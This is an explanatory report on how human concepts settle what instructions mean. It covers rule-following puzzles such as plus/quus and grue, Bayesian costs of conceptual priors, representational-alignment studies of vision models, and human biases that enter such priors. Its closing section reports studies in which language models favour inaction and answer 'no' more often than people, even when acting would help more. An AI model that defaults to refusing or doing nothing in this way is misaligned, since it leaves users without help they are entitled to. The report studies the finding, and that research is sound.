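# The costs of building human concepts into AI systems that interpret instructions

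## How human concepts settle what an instruction means

In this report, "interpreter" means the AI system, or the part of it, that works out what an instruction asks for. If a user tells the system to clear the old drafts out of a folder, the interpreter must settle what counts as a draft and how old is old, because the instruction specifies neither. People seldom notice such gaps because they fill them with concepts they share. One proposal in AI safety is to give machines the same help by building into the interpreter a preference for meanings that come naturally to humans. Both the serious argument for this proposal and its costs stem from a problem in the philosophy of language: no set of words and examples, however large, fixes a single meaning.

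### Plus, quus and grue

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, working from remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that a person means addition by the word "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his case. Suppose a woman has done many sums, all of them with numbers below 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she has got it wrong by her own standards, because the function she has always meant by "plus" is quus:

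$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On that reading, she should have answered 5. Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks for a fact about her that rules it out. That fact can't be found in her past sums, because they all used numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same answers.

More practice does not help, because the sceptic can move the limit past whatever numbers she has reached. Putting the rule into words does not help either, since those words need interpreting as much as "plus" did. How she would answer if asked also fails to settle what she means. People have finite brains, and the sceptic can place the limit among numbers too large for anyone to handle. People also make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her habits fix her meaning, then 28 is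 the correct answer to the question as she means it. An interpreter that learns by watching its user has the same problem, because it would observe the same behaviour whether the user was making a consistent mistake or meant something unusual.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, applied the puzzle to language models. They took models trained to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Every model was close to perfect within the lengths it had seen, but its accuracy collapsed beyond them. The researchers also tried six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a good deal, but none eliminated the sharp drop in accuracy. So those models had learned something other than addition. As Barman and colleagues point out, even success would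 not have proved that the models had learned addition, because a longer test still covers only a finite number of sums.

Nelson Goodman had found the same gap in ordinary description in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain time, say midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose a user teaches a sorting robot by example, putting a thousand green emeralds into the left-hand bin this afternoon. Every emerald is both green and grue. Tomorrow the robot digs up two new stones, one green and one blue. The green stone goes left if the lesson was that green things go left, but the blue one does if the lesson was that grue things go left. The thousand examples fit both readings equally well. Adding the words "put the green ones on the left" would not help, because everything the user has ever called "green" was also grue.

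### The ranking an interpreter brings with it

People do not hesitate over any of this. They go on without trouble because they rank the possible meanings before the evidence at hand comes in. Such a ranking is a conceptual prior, and Bayes's rule shows how much work it does. If *D* is the record of examples so far, then

$$\frac{P(\text{plus}\mid D)}{P(\text{quus}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{plus})}{P(D\mid \text{quus})}\times\frac{P(\text{plus})}{P(\text{quus})}$$

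Plus and quus predict every small sum equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however many small sums there are, and the final odds equal the starting odds.

Every interpreter needs a prior of some kind. A machine that gave equal weight to every function that fits the past examples could not choose an answer to 68 + 57. For each function that returns 125, there is another that returns 126 and another that returns 5, and all three agree on every other input. A machine that does answer has ranked the functions somehow, even if nobody wrote the ranking down. The ranking may be built into the architecture of a network or the order in which a program searches through hypotheses.

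Guesses about what a person wants have the same weakness, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Given any sensible account of someone's beliefs and desires that fits her behaviour, we can pick two possible worlds that are alike in everything she observes and does, and swap the probabilities and values the account assigns to them. The new account fits her behaviour exactly as well. After enough of these swaps, the account describes a person who longs for horrors just out of her sight. Lewis also gives a milder example of a person who wants to live long unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants her life to last an even number of weeks. We assume, without checking, that people simply want a long life.

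### Eligible meanings

Lewis's remedy was to look at the candidate meanings themselves. A word's meaning depends partly on how speakers use it and partly on how well suited a candidate is to be meant, which he called its eligibility. Adding large numbers is doing the same thing as adding small ones, whereas quadding (his verb for computing quus) means switching to something else, so it is "worse by a disjunction". A person who has never thought about the matter therefore means addition by default. She could mean quus, but only if she said or thought something that counted in its favour. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree. Silver things form a better class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, which still rank far above an utterly random collection.

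That second paper was a reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if one is free to choose what its words refer to. As Sider (2024) explains in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, one can find a mathematical model in which the theory holds, pair its members with physical objects, and let each word refer to the objects paired with whatever it picked out in the model. According to Putnam, adding a sentence about how words really refer changes nothing, because that sentence can be reinterpreted in the same way. Lewis answered that the interpretation has to obey the constraint, and that stating the constraint as one more sentence to interpret doesn't help. Similarly, a line in the prompt that asks for the natural reading can steer an interpreter that already ranks meanings sensibly, but the interpreter needs a prior over meanings to understand that line.

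To rank meanings, one needs a measure. Lewis's was length of definition, and Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, works it out in detail. Choose a privileged language *L* with some logical vocabulary and a stock of basic predicates. The cost of a property is the length of its shortest definition in *L*, which one can measure crudely by counting logical connectives. The cost of a whole interpretation *I* is the sum of the costs of the meanings it gives to each word *w*. The best interpretation strikes the best balance between low cost and fit with the way people use the words. In symbols:

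$$\text{score}(I) = \text{fit}(I) - \lambda \sum_{w} \text{length}_L\big(I(w)\big)$$

Lewis left the rate of exchange, λ here, vague, and accepted that some words would have slightly indeterminate meanings as a result.

If "green", "blue" and "observed before *t*" (*G*, *B* and *O*) are basic words of *L*, then green needs no connectives, while grue, which is (*G* ∧ *O*) ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*O*), needs four. Both fit the thousand emeralds, so green is preferred for its shorter definition. But Goodman noticed that we could instead replace "green" and "blue" with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where a thing is bleen if it is blue and someone has observed it before *t*, or green and nobody has. Grue then needs no connectives, and green, which is (grue ∧ *O*) ∨ (bleen ∧ ¬*O*), needs four. We therefore can't rank concepts by the length of their definitions until we have chosen a language.

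Williams shows that only ranking meanings word by word may fail to yield a best interpretation. Suppose interpretations A, B and C rank in the order A, B, C for "rock", B, C, A for "tree" and C, A, B for "human". Then A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A designer who only asks people which of two meanings seems more natural could end up in this circle. Giving each meaning a numerical score and adding the scores across words avoids it.

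### Physics or English

Lewis took *L* from physics, so its basic predicates would name properties such as mass and charge, and the resulting ranking would be objective. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a property that is more natural than another would still be more natural if human interests had been very different or intelligent life had never existed. An objective ranking has an appeal for AI because a machine and its user live in the same world and could agree about its divisions without either copying the other.

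The things people ask for are hard to define in terms of physics. Lewis admitted that it takes long chains of definition to get from quarks to cats, pencils and puddles, but trusted that gerrymandered classes would need far longer ones. Williams has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. An earlier paper, Williams (2007), describes conditions under which Lewis's measure picks out the wrong meanings. Theodore Sider raised the worry that green and grue both have infinitely long definitions in physical terms, in which case they tie and the ranking fails on the example that motivated it. Addition also poses a problem. Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and physical properties. A clear physical ranking may also be of little use to a waiter,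 since people order cappuccinos even though being a cappuccino is a less natural property than consisting entirely of carbon dioxide molecules.

Physics may also have been the wrong place to look for the concepts an interpreter needs. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, by Weatherson, distinguishes two kinds of naturalness. In metaphysics, natural properties make for objective resemblance and figure in laws. In reasoning, they let people generalise from a few cases. Colours are very natural in the second sense, though not in the first. On Weatherson's reading, "use plus naturalness" is only a useful approximation to Lewis's theory of meaning. In the full theory, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, we interpret people as having reasonable beliefs, and their beliefs and desires determine what their words mean. If he is right, an interpreter needs the concepts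 that make sense of a person's beliefs and wishes, wherever those concepts come from.

The alternative is to take *L* from people. Williams considers the extreme case in which *L* is English and calls the result "parochial" eligibility. He first objects by asking why *L* should be English and not French. The calculation is the same as before, but it now measures human-relative naturalness, or how easily a category comes to people. Shoes and cappuccinos carry no penalty. Lewis would have rejected this approach, because he held that taking an interest in a property does not make it natural. But he was trying to explain how there can be meaning at all in a physical world. Someone building an interpreter can set that question aside, since the users already mean things and the task is to find out what they mean.

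### Three ways to build human concepts in

A designer can act on this in three main ways. Each produces an explicit prior, meaning one that somebody chose and built in.

The most literal approach ranks candidate meanings. The interpreter generates several readings of an instruction, perhaps as short programs or plans, and scores each on how simply it can be stated in human terms and how well it fits what the user has said and done. It then acts on the highest-scoring reading, or asks the user when the top two are close. The robot keeps "sort by grue" as a candidate with a low score. If the user kept dropping blue stones into the left-hand bin after midnight, that reading could still become the highest-scoring one.

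Training on human similarity judgments changes the model's internal representations instead. Researchers show people three pictures or three words at a time, ask which is the odd one out, and collect many answers. They then adjust the model until items that people judge similar are close together in its representations. The degree of match between the model and people is called representational alignment. Researchers often measure it by computing the similarity of every pair of items, once for the model and once for people, and comparing the two sets of numbers. A model trained this way generalizes from a few examples to the items near them. Green stones are close together whatever the date, so the robot sends tomorrow's green stone left without anyone having scored grue.

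A concept bottleneck is stricter. The designers list concepts with human names, such as colour, size and transparency. One part of the model estimates each concept from the input, and another part computes the decision from those estimates alone. If the list has no entry for when someone first observed a stone, the model cannot learn to sort by grue, even if the user wants it to. The model also cannot learn any other distinction that the list omits, which sometimes makes it less accurate.

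Language models mostly generalise by green rather than grue without any of this, because they learn from text by people who sort things by colour and never by grue. This learned prior may agree with an explicit one on every case that anyone tries, but the two differ in who settled them and what people can do about them. People can read and amend a ranking rule or a bottleneck's list, and the architecture enforces the list every time the model decides. Similarity training is closer to a learned prior, since the finished network is as hard to read as any other, but somebody chose the judgments it had to match and can check how well it matches them. A learned prior has no such target, so people have to test it to find out what it favours, and this brings back the problem raised by Kripke's sceptic, because any finite set of test results fits more than one rule.

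### Why build them in

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot share human values until they share the concepts in which people hold them. In one of its examples, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches, and the child believes that the tall glass has more. Even if both care a great deal about fair shares, they will quarrel, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume. Teaching the child more about fairness will not end the quarrel.

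People share bodies and experiences, which limits how far their concepts differ. A machine lacks that background, and its fluency can hide this. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. Everything the linguist can observe fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". In the same way, a machine might use a word correctly in every test and still attach a different concept to it. They cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, as they describe it, the system had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk. The car's designers already knew that pedestrians matter, but that did not prevent the failure. Rane and colleagues also describe an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Its makers chose the training pictures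 to produce exactly that fault, so the example shows how the fault can arise but not how common it is.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a machine needs humanlike concepts before it can learn human values. People teach it values through rules, examples and corrections, and it has to extend these to new cases using whatever concepts it has. If its concepts differ from ours, further training on values makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing, even as it fluently agrees with us. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they rank highly, has the same problem. It trains behaviour, and Rane and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it leads a model to form humanlike concepts. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends a similar order, in which people and machines must first be able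 to process each other's representations of a situation. It grants that feedback training works where this mutual understanding is already tacitly in place. Everyday requests presumably meet that condition, so trouble is more likely with unusual ones.

These are reasons for a designer to want shared concepts, but they do not yet show that the designer has to supply them. Rane and colleagues put much of their hope in models that tie words to sight and touch and that adjust through conversation, and current models handle a vast range of ordinary instructions using only learned priors. An explicit prior adds a standard to check a model against. Rane and colleagues suggest that psychologists could find out what most adults picture when they hear "apple" and how many think first of a green one, and that designers could then require a machine to share at least that much. If a system is going to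 act in situations that nobody can rehearse, it seems better to rely on a preference for human readings that someone has specified and checked than on one that has merely held up so far.

The juice example is awkward, however, because the adult and the child are both human, but only the adult is right about the juice. An interpreter that copied the child would share out drinks by the height of the liquid.

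Copying human concepts has four main drawbacks. The system copies human biases and mistaken categories along with the useful concepts. People divide up the world differently, so someone has to decide whose concepts to build into the prior. An interpreter that takes every instruction in the user's terms may be worse at telling the user that those terms are wrong. And a system that has to use human categories may lose abilities that depend on finer distinctions than people make.

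## How much evidence a wrong prior costs

When a user means something other than the concept her interpreter's prior favours, her words and actions can still correct the interpreter. Bayes's rule gives the amount of evidence this takes, and the amount the same prior saves when she does mean the favoured concept.

### Ten extra observations

Suppose a mineralogist tells a sorting robot to put the green stones in the left-hand bin. In her laboratory, "the green ones" is shorthand for stones that contain copper. The robot's prior favours everyday concepts, so it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for colour over copper. It then watches her sort some stones by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each stone she places be twice as probable if she means copper as it would be if she meant colour. Each stone then doubles the odds on copper, and after *n* stones

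$$\frac{P(\text{copper}\mid n \text{ stones})}{P(\text{colour}\mid n \text{ stones})} = 2^{n}\times\frac{1}{1000}$$

After ten stones the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. To be 95% confident of copper, the robot needs odds of 19 to 1, so 2ⁿ must reach 19,000. That happens at the fifteenth stone. A robot with no preference between the two readings would be that confident after five.

| Stones observed | Confidence in copper, starting from 1,000 to 1 against | Confidence in copper, starting from equal odds |
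|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 97.0% | over 99.99% |

If the prior favours the wrong concept by *K* to 1 and each observation favours the right one by *r* to 1, overcoming the prior takes log *K* / log *r* extra observations. This number rises slowly with the strength of the prior. At odds of a million to one, the mineralogist would need twenty extra stones, only ten more than at a thousand to one. Weak evidence makes a much bigger difference. If each stone favoured copper by only 1.1 to 1, the mineralogist would need 73 extra stones to overcome the original prior. If the observations favoured neither concept, as with plus and quus, no number of them would be enough.

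Now suppose that she does mean colour, and that each stone favours colour by 2 to 1. The robot with the prior is 99.9% confident before she touches a stone. The neutral robot needs five stones to reach 95% and ten to reach 99.9%. By the 95% standard, the prior saves five observations when it is right and adds ten when it is wrong, so it breaks even if it is wrong one time in three. If people mean the unusual reading only once in a thousand instructions, the prior saves far more observations than it adds. But the mineralogist may have to provide the extra observations every time she uses a term from her trade, while most users never do.

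The example is also optimistic, because every stone provides evidence in the right direction. If one stone in three favoured colour by the same factor of two, each stone would provide a third as much net evidence on average, and the robot would need about thirty to reach even odds.

### Zero priors and unasked questions

A soft prior gives every reading some chance, however small, while a hard prior gives some readings none. If the robot's starting odds on copper are zero, doubling them any number of times leaves them at zero. A concept bottleneck is a hard prior in this sense, because a concept missing from its list cannot affect the answer.

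Bayes's rule compares only the readings on the robot's list, so a robot with a hard prior can also become very sure of a wrong one. Suppose the list contains "green" and "heavy" but nothing about copper, and the stones with copper tend to be heavy. After enough stones, the robot may be almost certain that the mineralogist is sorting by weight, and its final odds would not show that the right reading was missing.

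A soft prior avoids this problem as long as the robot keeps getting evidence. In the example, providing that evidence took no extra work from the mineralogist, because the robot watched her sort stones. But people usually delegate a job to avoid doing it themselves, and then the robot can learn what they meant only by asking or by getting it wrong.

Whether it asks depends on its confidence. Let *p* be its confidence in its preferred reading, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong reading and *c* the cost of bothering the user. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

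$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

At equal odds, the robot asks whenever a mistake is more than twice as bad as asking a question. At 1,000 to 1, it asks only if a mistake is more than 1,001 times as bad. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the robot will not ask until it has watched her sort four stones, and if she sorts none for it, it will never ask. Yet asking is the easiest way to correct the robot, because an answer that is right 99 times in 100 provides evidence of 99 to 1, as much as six or seven stones.

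If the odds of 1,000 to 1 are accurate, not asking is the right policy on average. But the odds may be a designer's guess, or they may be accurate for the public and badly wrong for people in a mineralogy laboratory. The robot's confidence is the same in every case, so it can't be used to detect the error. Designers can make the robot ask before any high-stakes or irreversible step, however confident it is, but then the many users who intended the ordinary meaning have to answer needless questions.

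### Learning through a noisy channel

The robot had a prior probability for each of two readings, but a trained neural network's prior lies in which things it represents as similar, because that determines how it generalises from an example. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives a theory of how a mismatch between these similarities and human ones affects learning from a few examples.

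Their unit is the similarity triplet, a question of the form "is object *i* closer to object *j* than to object *k*?" The answer is yes or no, so it carries one bit of information. A set of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 distinct triplets, or 360 for ten objects. The full list of answers describes how an agent (a person or a network) represents the set. Two agents' representational alignment is the share of triplets on which they agree.

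Learning can be modeled as a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Both know the same *n* objects, but only Alice can see a new one. She answers triplet questions about it, and Bob uses her answers to try to work out where it belongs among the others. If the two agree on every triplet and the objects vary along *d* dimensions, Bob needs on the order of *d* log *n* answers.

Now let ε be the chance that a triplet is flipped, meaning that Alice's answer is the opposite of the one that holds in Bob's representation. (The paper's printed definition makes ε the chance that they agree, but its proofs require the chance that they disagree.) Bob is in the position of someone at the end of a telegraph line that reverses each bit with probability ε. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the useful information that gets through per bit sent:

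$$C = 1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The number of answers Bob needs therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − H(ε)).

| Chance that a triplet is flipped (ε) | Answers needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 times |
| 0.25 | 5.3 times |
| 0.4 | 34 times |
| 0.5 | no number is enough |
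| 0.75 | 5.3 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 1 |

At ε = 0.5, Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses. Beyond that point, the amount of evidence needed falls again, because a line that reverses nine bits in ten is as informative as one that reverses one in ten, as long as Bob knows to reverse every answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predict a U-shaped curve for few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples), in which models that agree with people very often or very rarely should do better than those in between.

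The last three rows of the table, where ε is above 0.5, hold only if Bob knows that he usually disagrees with Alice. If ε is 0.9 and he takes Alice's answers as correct, he will be wrong about nine answers in ten, and further answers will make him more confident in his mistakes. To discover the reversal, he has to compare his judgments with hers on objects they have both seen, and he needs a reason to do so, which the confident robot in the laboratory did not have.

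A later experiment fits this reading. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) arranged objects on a grid and had a teacher reveal one labelled example from each class to a student, who then labelled the rest. They rearranged the teacher's grid to lower its alignment with the student's and, separately, corrupted the teacher's labels. The students had no indication of how reliable the teacher was. In simulations, more alignment always helped as long as the teacher's error rate was not too high, and the study reports no recovery at low alignment. Results from 480 human students showed broadly the same pattern. Students were about as accurate with an error-free teacher at an alignment of 0.3 as with a teacher that got 40% of labels wrong at an alignment of 0.8.

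The human students were less predictable when each class filled a column of the grid. Several labelled the objects in tile-like patterns instead, and the researchers suggest that people have a strong prior against classes shaped like columns. If so, the students' own prior was wrong for this task, and one example per class gave them little evidence to overcome it.

The theory may understate the harm of a mismatch in two ways. First, the factors in the table are lower bounds, reached only when the sender adds the right redundancy for the noise on the line, which a user giving examples does not do. Second, the theory treats flips as random, whereas real disagreements cluster. A robot that represents colour, size and shape as people do but has no concept of copper could agree with the mineralogist on 99% of triplets about ordinary objects. According to the table, it would need about 9% more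 evidence, yet it could fail on exactly the stones she cares about. High average alignment is therefore weak evidence that an interpreter will understand any particular instruction.

The theory also counts Bob as successful when he puts the new object where Alice would put it, whether or not she is right. Sucholutsky and Griffiths introduce their paper with a sixteenth-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction and learns little because he has the wrong concepts. If the alchemist were the teacher, a perfectly aligned student would learn alchemy very efficiently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge this limitation, writing that for protein folding and drug design, a model should align with the laws that govern the system and not with people.

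### The test on 491 vision models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing computer vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured alignment in three ways, one of which was agreement on triplets. They then gave each model between 1 and 80 examples of each class in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured how well it classified the remaining pictures.

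The five most aligned models learned far better than the others at every number of examples. The five least aligned generally beat the five closest to the average. The three groups finished in the same order on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that most image classifiers misclassify. When the researchers ranked models by triplet agreement, the top five classified 44.6% of these photographs correctly, compared with 30.0% for the bottom five and 18.4% for the middle five.

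A straight line fit the relationship poorly across all 491 models. The correlation between alignment and accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 0.20 to 0.28, depending on the measure, after controlling for each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Few-shot performance followed the square of a model's distance from average alignment much more closely, as expected if the relationship is U-shaped.

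The lowest point of this U is at the average alignment of the 491 models, whereas the theory predicts it where a model and people agree on half of all triplets. A model with below-average alignment could therefore still agree with people more often than not, in which case reversing people's answers would only hurt it. The low-alignment models may have done well simply because the researchers trained a new classifier on top of each model, and such a classifier can use any consistent structure, including structure that no person would notice.

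Good training data could also explain the other end of the curve. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a model's agreement with people depends heavily on its training data and objective, but hardly at all on its size and architecture. Larger and more varied data might make a model both more humanlike and better at learning from few examples, without one causing the other. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy removes only part of the training data's influence.

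Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary, and that it may be better not to pursue it where human judgments are too scarce to achieve it. That advice is risky for an interpreter because it relies on the half of the U-shaped curve that has weaker evidence. Their later paper *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* keeps the U-shape for few-shot learning but describes alignment with human representations as a prerequisite for sharing human values.

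### Reorganising vision models around human judgments

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when researchers deliberately give a model a more human prior, which comparing existing models cannot show. A team led from Google DeepMind did the work, and *Nature* published it in November 2025. The team started from the problem that vision models distinguish dog breeds well but miss broader relations. One standard classifier placed lizards far from other animals and close to plants and fruit, which often share their colours, textures and backgrounds.

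The human judgments came from THINGS, a dataset in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. That is a great many choices but very few pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that large models trained directly on so few images overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. The team therefore proceeded in three steps:

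1. They froze a strong existing model and trained only a small linear adjustment to its output, with a penalty for disturbing the similarities it had already learned. This raised its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement among people sets a ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They used the adjusted model as a stand-in for people. It judged ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, giving a probability for each possible choice, so that the new dataset recorded doubtful cases as doubtful.
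3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A further penalty kept each student's internal weights close to their original values.

The last penalty works like a soft prior in favour of what the student already knew, which the new judgments have to outweigh.

The students' choices came to match people's much more often. A standard image classifier rose from 34.9%, barely above chance, to 60.5% on the THINGS choices. On a new set of comparisons between broadly different categories, it rose from 36.1% to 67.7%. Individual people matched the majority choice 61.9% of the time, less often than the model did. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of the aligned models with their originals and also found a gain on triplets, from 48.0% to 57.9%.

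The aligned models also did better at practical tasks. When they learned categories from a single picture of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every model improved on tests where, for example, it learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Learning from a single picture is the most relevant of these tests for an interpreter, because a user who points to one example and says "find more like this" is setting the same problem.

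The students' single-picture gain came mainly from imitating a stronger model, not from the human judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a stand-in that they had not adjusted to match people, most of the gain remained. The adjusted stand-in still gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically reliable advantage. The human judgments contributed much more to agreement with people. The classifier that reached 60.5% with the adjusted stand-in reached only 47.5% without the adjustment.

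Some models also got worse at some tasks. Two versions of SigLIP, a strong model trained on pictures with captions, became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. Its successor, SigLIP2, gained almost nothing on tests with unfamiliar kinds of images and sometimes lost accuracy. DINO, a model that learns from pictures without labels, became worse at matching people's judgments about some distortions of small image patches. These changes were small, and the models that started out weakest usually gained the most. Training two models directly on the THINGS choices, a cruder method, did more harm. In almost every setting the team tried, it left the models worse than before at learning ImageNet categories from one picture.

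The effect of training on human similarity judgments also depends on the kind of similarity people judge. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used 20,000 sets of three artificial images that showed roughly the same subject but differed in features such as pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. Training on people's judgments of these images improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons and object outlining in 16 of 20, but it made the models worse at classifying natural photographs. A prior that emphasises layout and number helps with tasks that depend on them and hurts where other distinctions matter more.

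Training for accuracy can also make models match human perception less closely. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) studied a common family of vision models and found that larger size, longer training and stronger regularisation, which usually improve classification, consistently reduced their match with human judgments of image distortion. This kind of similarity is lower-level than the kind the DeepMind team worked on, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a designer has to choose which human judgments to match, and that matching them may reduce accuracy elsewhere.

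Most of the practical tests in the DeepMind study measure how well a model recovers categories that people already use, such as breeds of pet or types of scene. In the example of the mineralogist's robot, this corresponds to measuring how much evidence the prior saves when the user means the ordinary concept. The tests mostly don't measure how much extra evidence the robot would need when the user means a different one. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore context when judging similarity. A jeweller and a smelter would pick different odd ones out from the same three stones, and a single fixed set of similarities cannot match both choices.

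## Human biases that enter with the prior

A designer has to copy human concepts from ratings, choices or labels that particular people gave. If something distorted those answers, the training procedure can't separate the distortion from the concept, and the finished model applies both when it interprets instructions that the raters never saw. Random slips mostly cancel out over many answers, but a bias remains because it pulls many people's answers in the same direction.

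Distorted judgments of similarity and typicality enter mainly through similarity training. Errors in reasoning about risk and inaction enter when a model learns from people's choices or from their approval of its answers. Social stereotypes can enter in any of these ways, and also through the labels behind a list of named concepts.

### Similarity and typicality

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity does not behave like distance. He modelled the similarity of *a* to *b* as a balance between the features they share and the features only one of them has:

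$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

*A* and *B* are the two sets of features, *f* measures how salient a set is, and the weights vary with the task. People usually attend more to the thing they are asked about, so α exceeds β and the order of the comparison affects the answer. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea. Salience also changes with context. When asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary most resembled Austria, people most often picked Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland, they most often picked Hungary.

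Not all of these biases reach a model. Training on odd-one-out choices loses the asymmetry in people's similarity judgments, because the choices don't record direction and a network that stores similarity as the distance between two points gives the same number both ways. Training also averages the effects of context over whichever third pictures happened to appear with each pair. But the features that catch people's attention still count for more in every later comparison, whether or not they matter for the task.

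Typicality effects also enter with the prior. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people even rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. Suppose a user asks for "all the bird photos" in a wildlife archive, and the interpreter selects every animal similar enough to its typical bird. If robins score 0.9, bats 0.5 and penguins 0.4, a cut-off of 0.6 leaves out the penguins, and any cut-off low enough to include them also includes the bats. Both the user and the raters would have classified all three animals correctly, but the researchers had asked the raters only which animals looked alike.

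Language models can acquire a similar bias without any similarity training. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a model trained to predict words tends to reproduce the most frequent patterns of usage. Human feedback can then reinforce this tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that were already likely under a model before any feedback, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If annotators keep preferring conventional wedding speeches, the model may learn that "write a wedding speech" means a conventional one.

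It is less clear how far this goes. The same paper found that training on example answers can make a model's output less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after pretraining makes a model's own writing more predictable, but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges texts. If the same holds for readings of instructions, an interpreter that generates several readings and then scores them is more likely to go wrong in generating them than in scoring them. Even a fair scorer can't choose a reading that was never generated, so a moderate bias in generation could have the same effect as giving an unusual reading a prior of zero.

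### Errors about risk and inaction

Because of the framing effect, people often prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to an equally safe one with a 10% mortality rate. A user might ask for "the clinic where this operation is safest" when one clinic reports 90% survival and another reports 9% mortality. The second is slightly safer, but an interpreter with this bias could choose the first.

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a 1991 demonstration of it with 313 participants. Suppose a user with £10,000 in savings tells an assistant, "Don't let my savings lose value." Her account pays 1% while prices rise by 3%, so she loses about £200 of purchasing power in a year. Moving the money to an account that keeps up with prices costs a £50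 fee. If the assistant gives harm it causes five times the weight of harm it allows, the fee counts as £250, more than the £200 loss, and the assistant leaves the money where it is, having taken the instruction to mean "don't do anything that costs me money".

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured this bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. The first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 people and four models that have since been superseded (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct). In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent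 rewordings of the dilemmas, and a third used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models' answers kept changing with the wording, while people's stayed fairly stable.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of the same question differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

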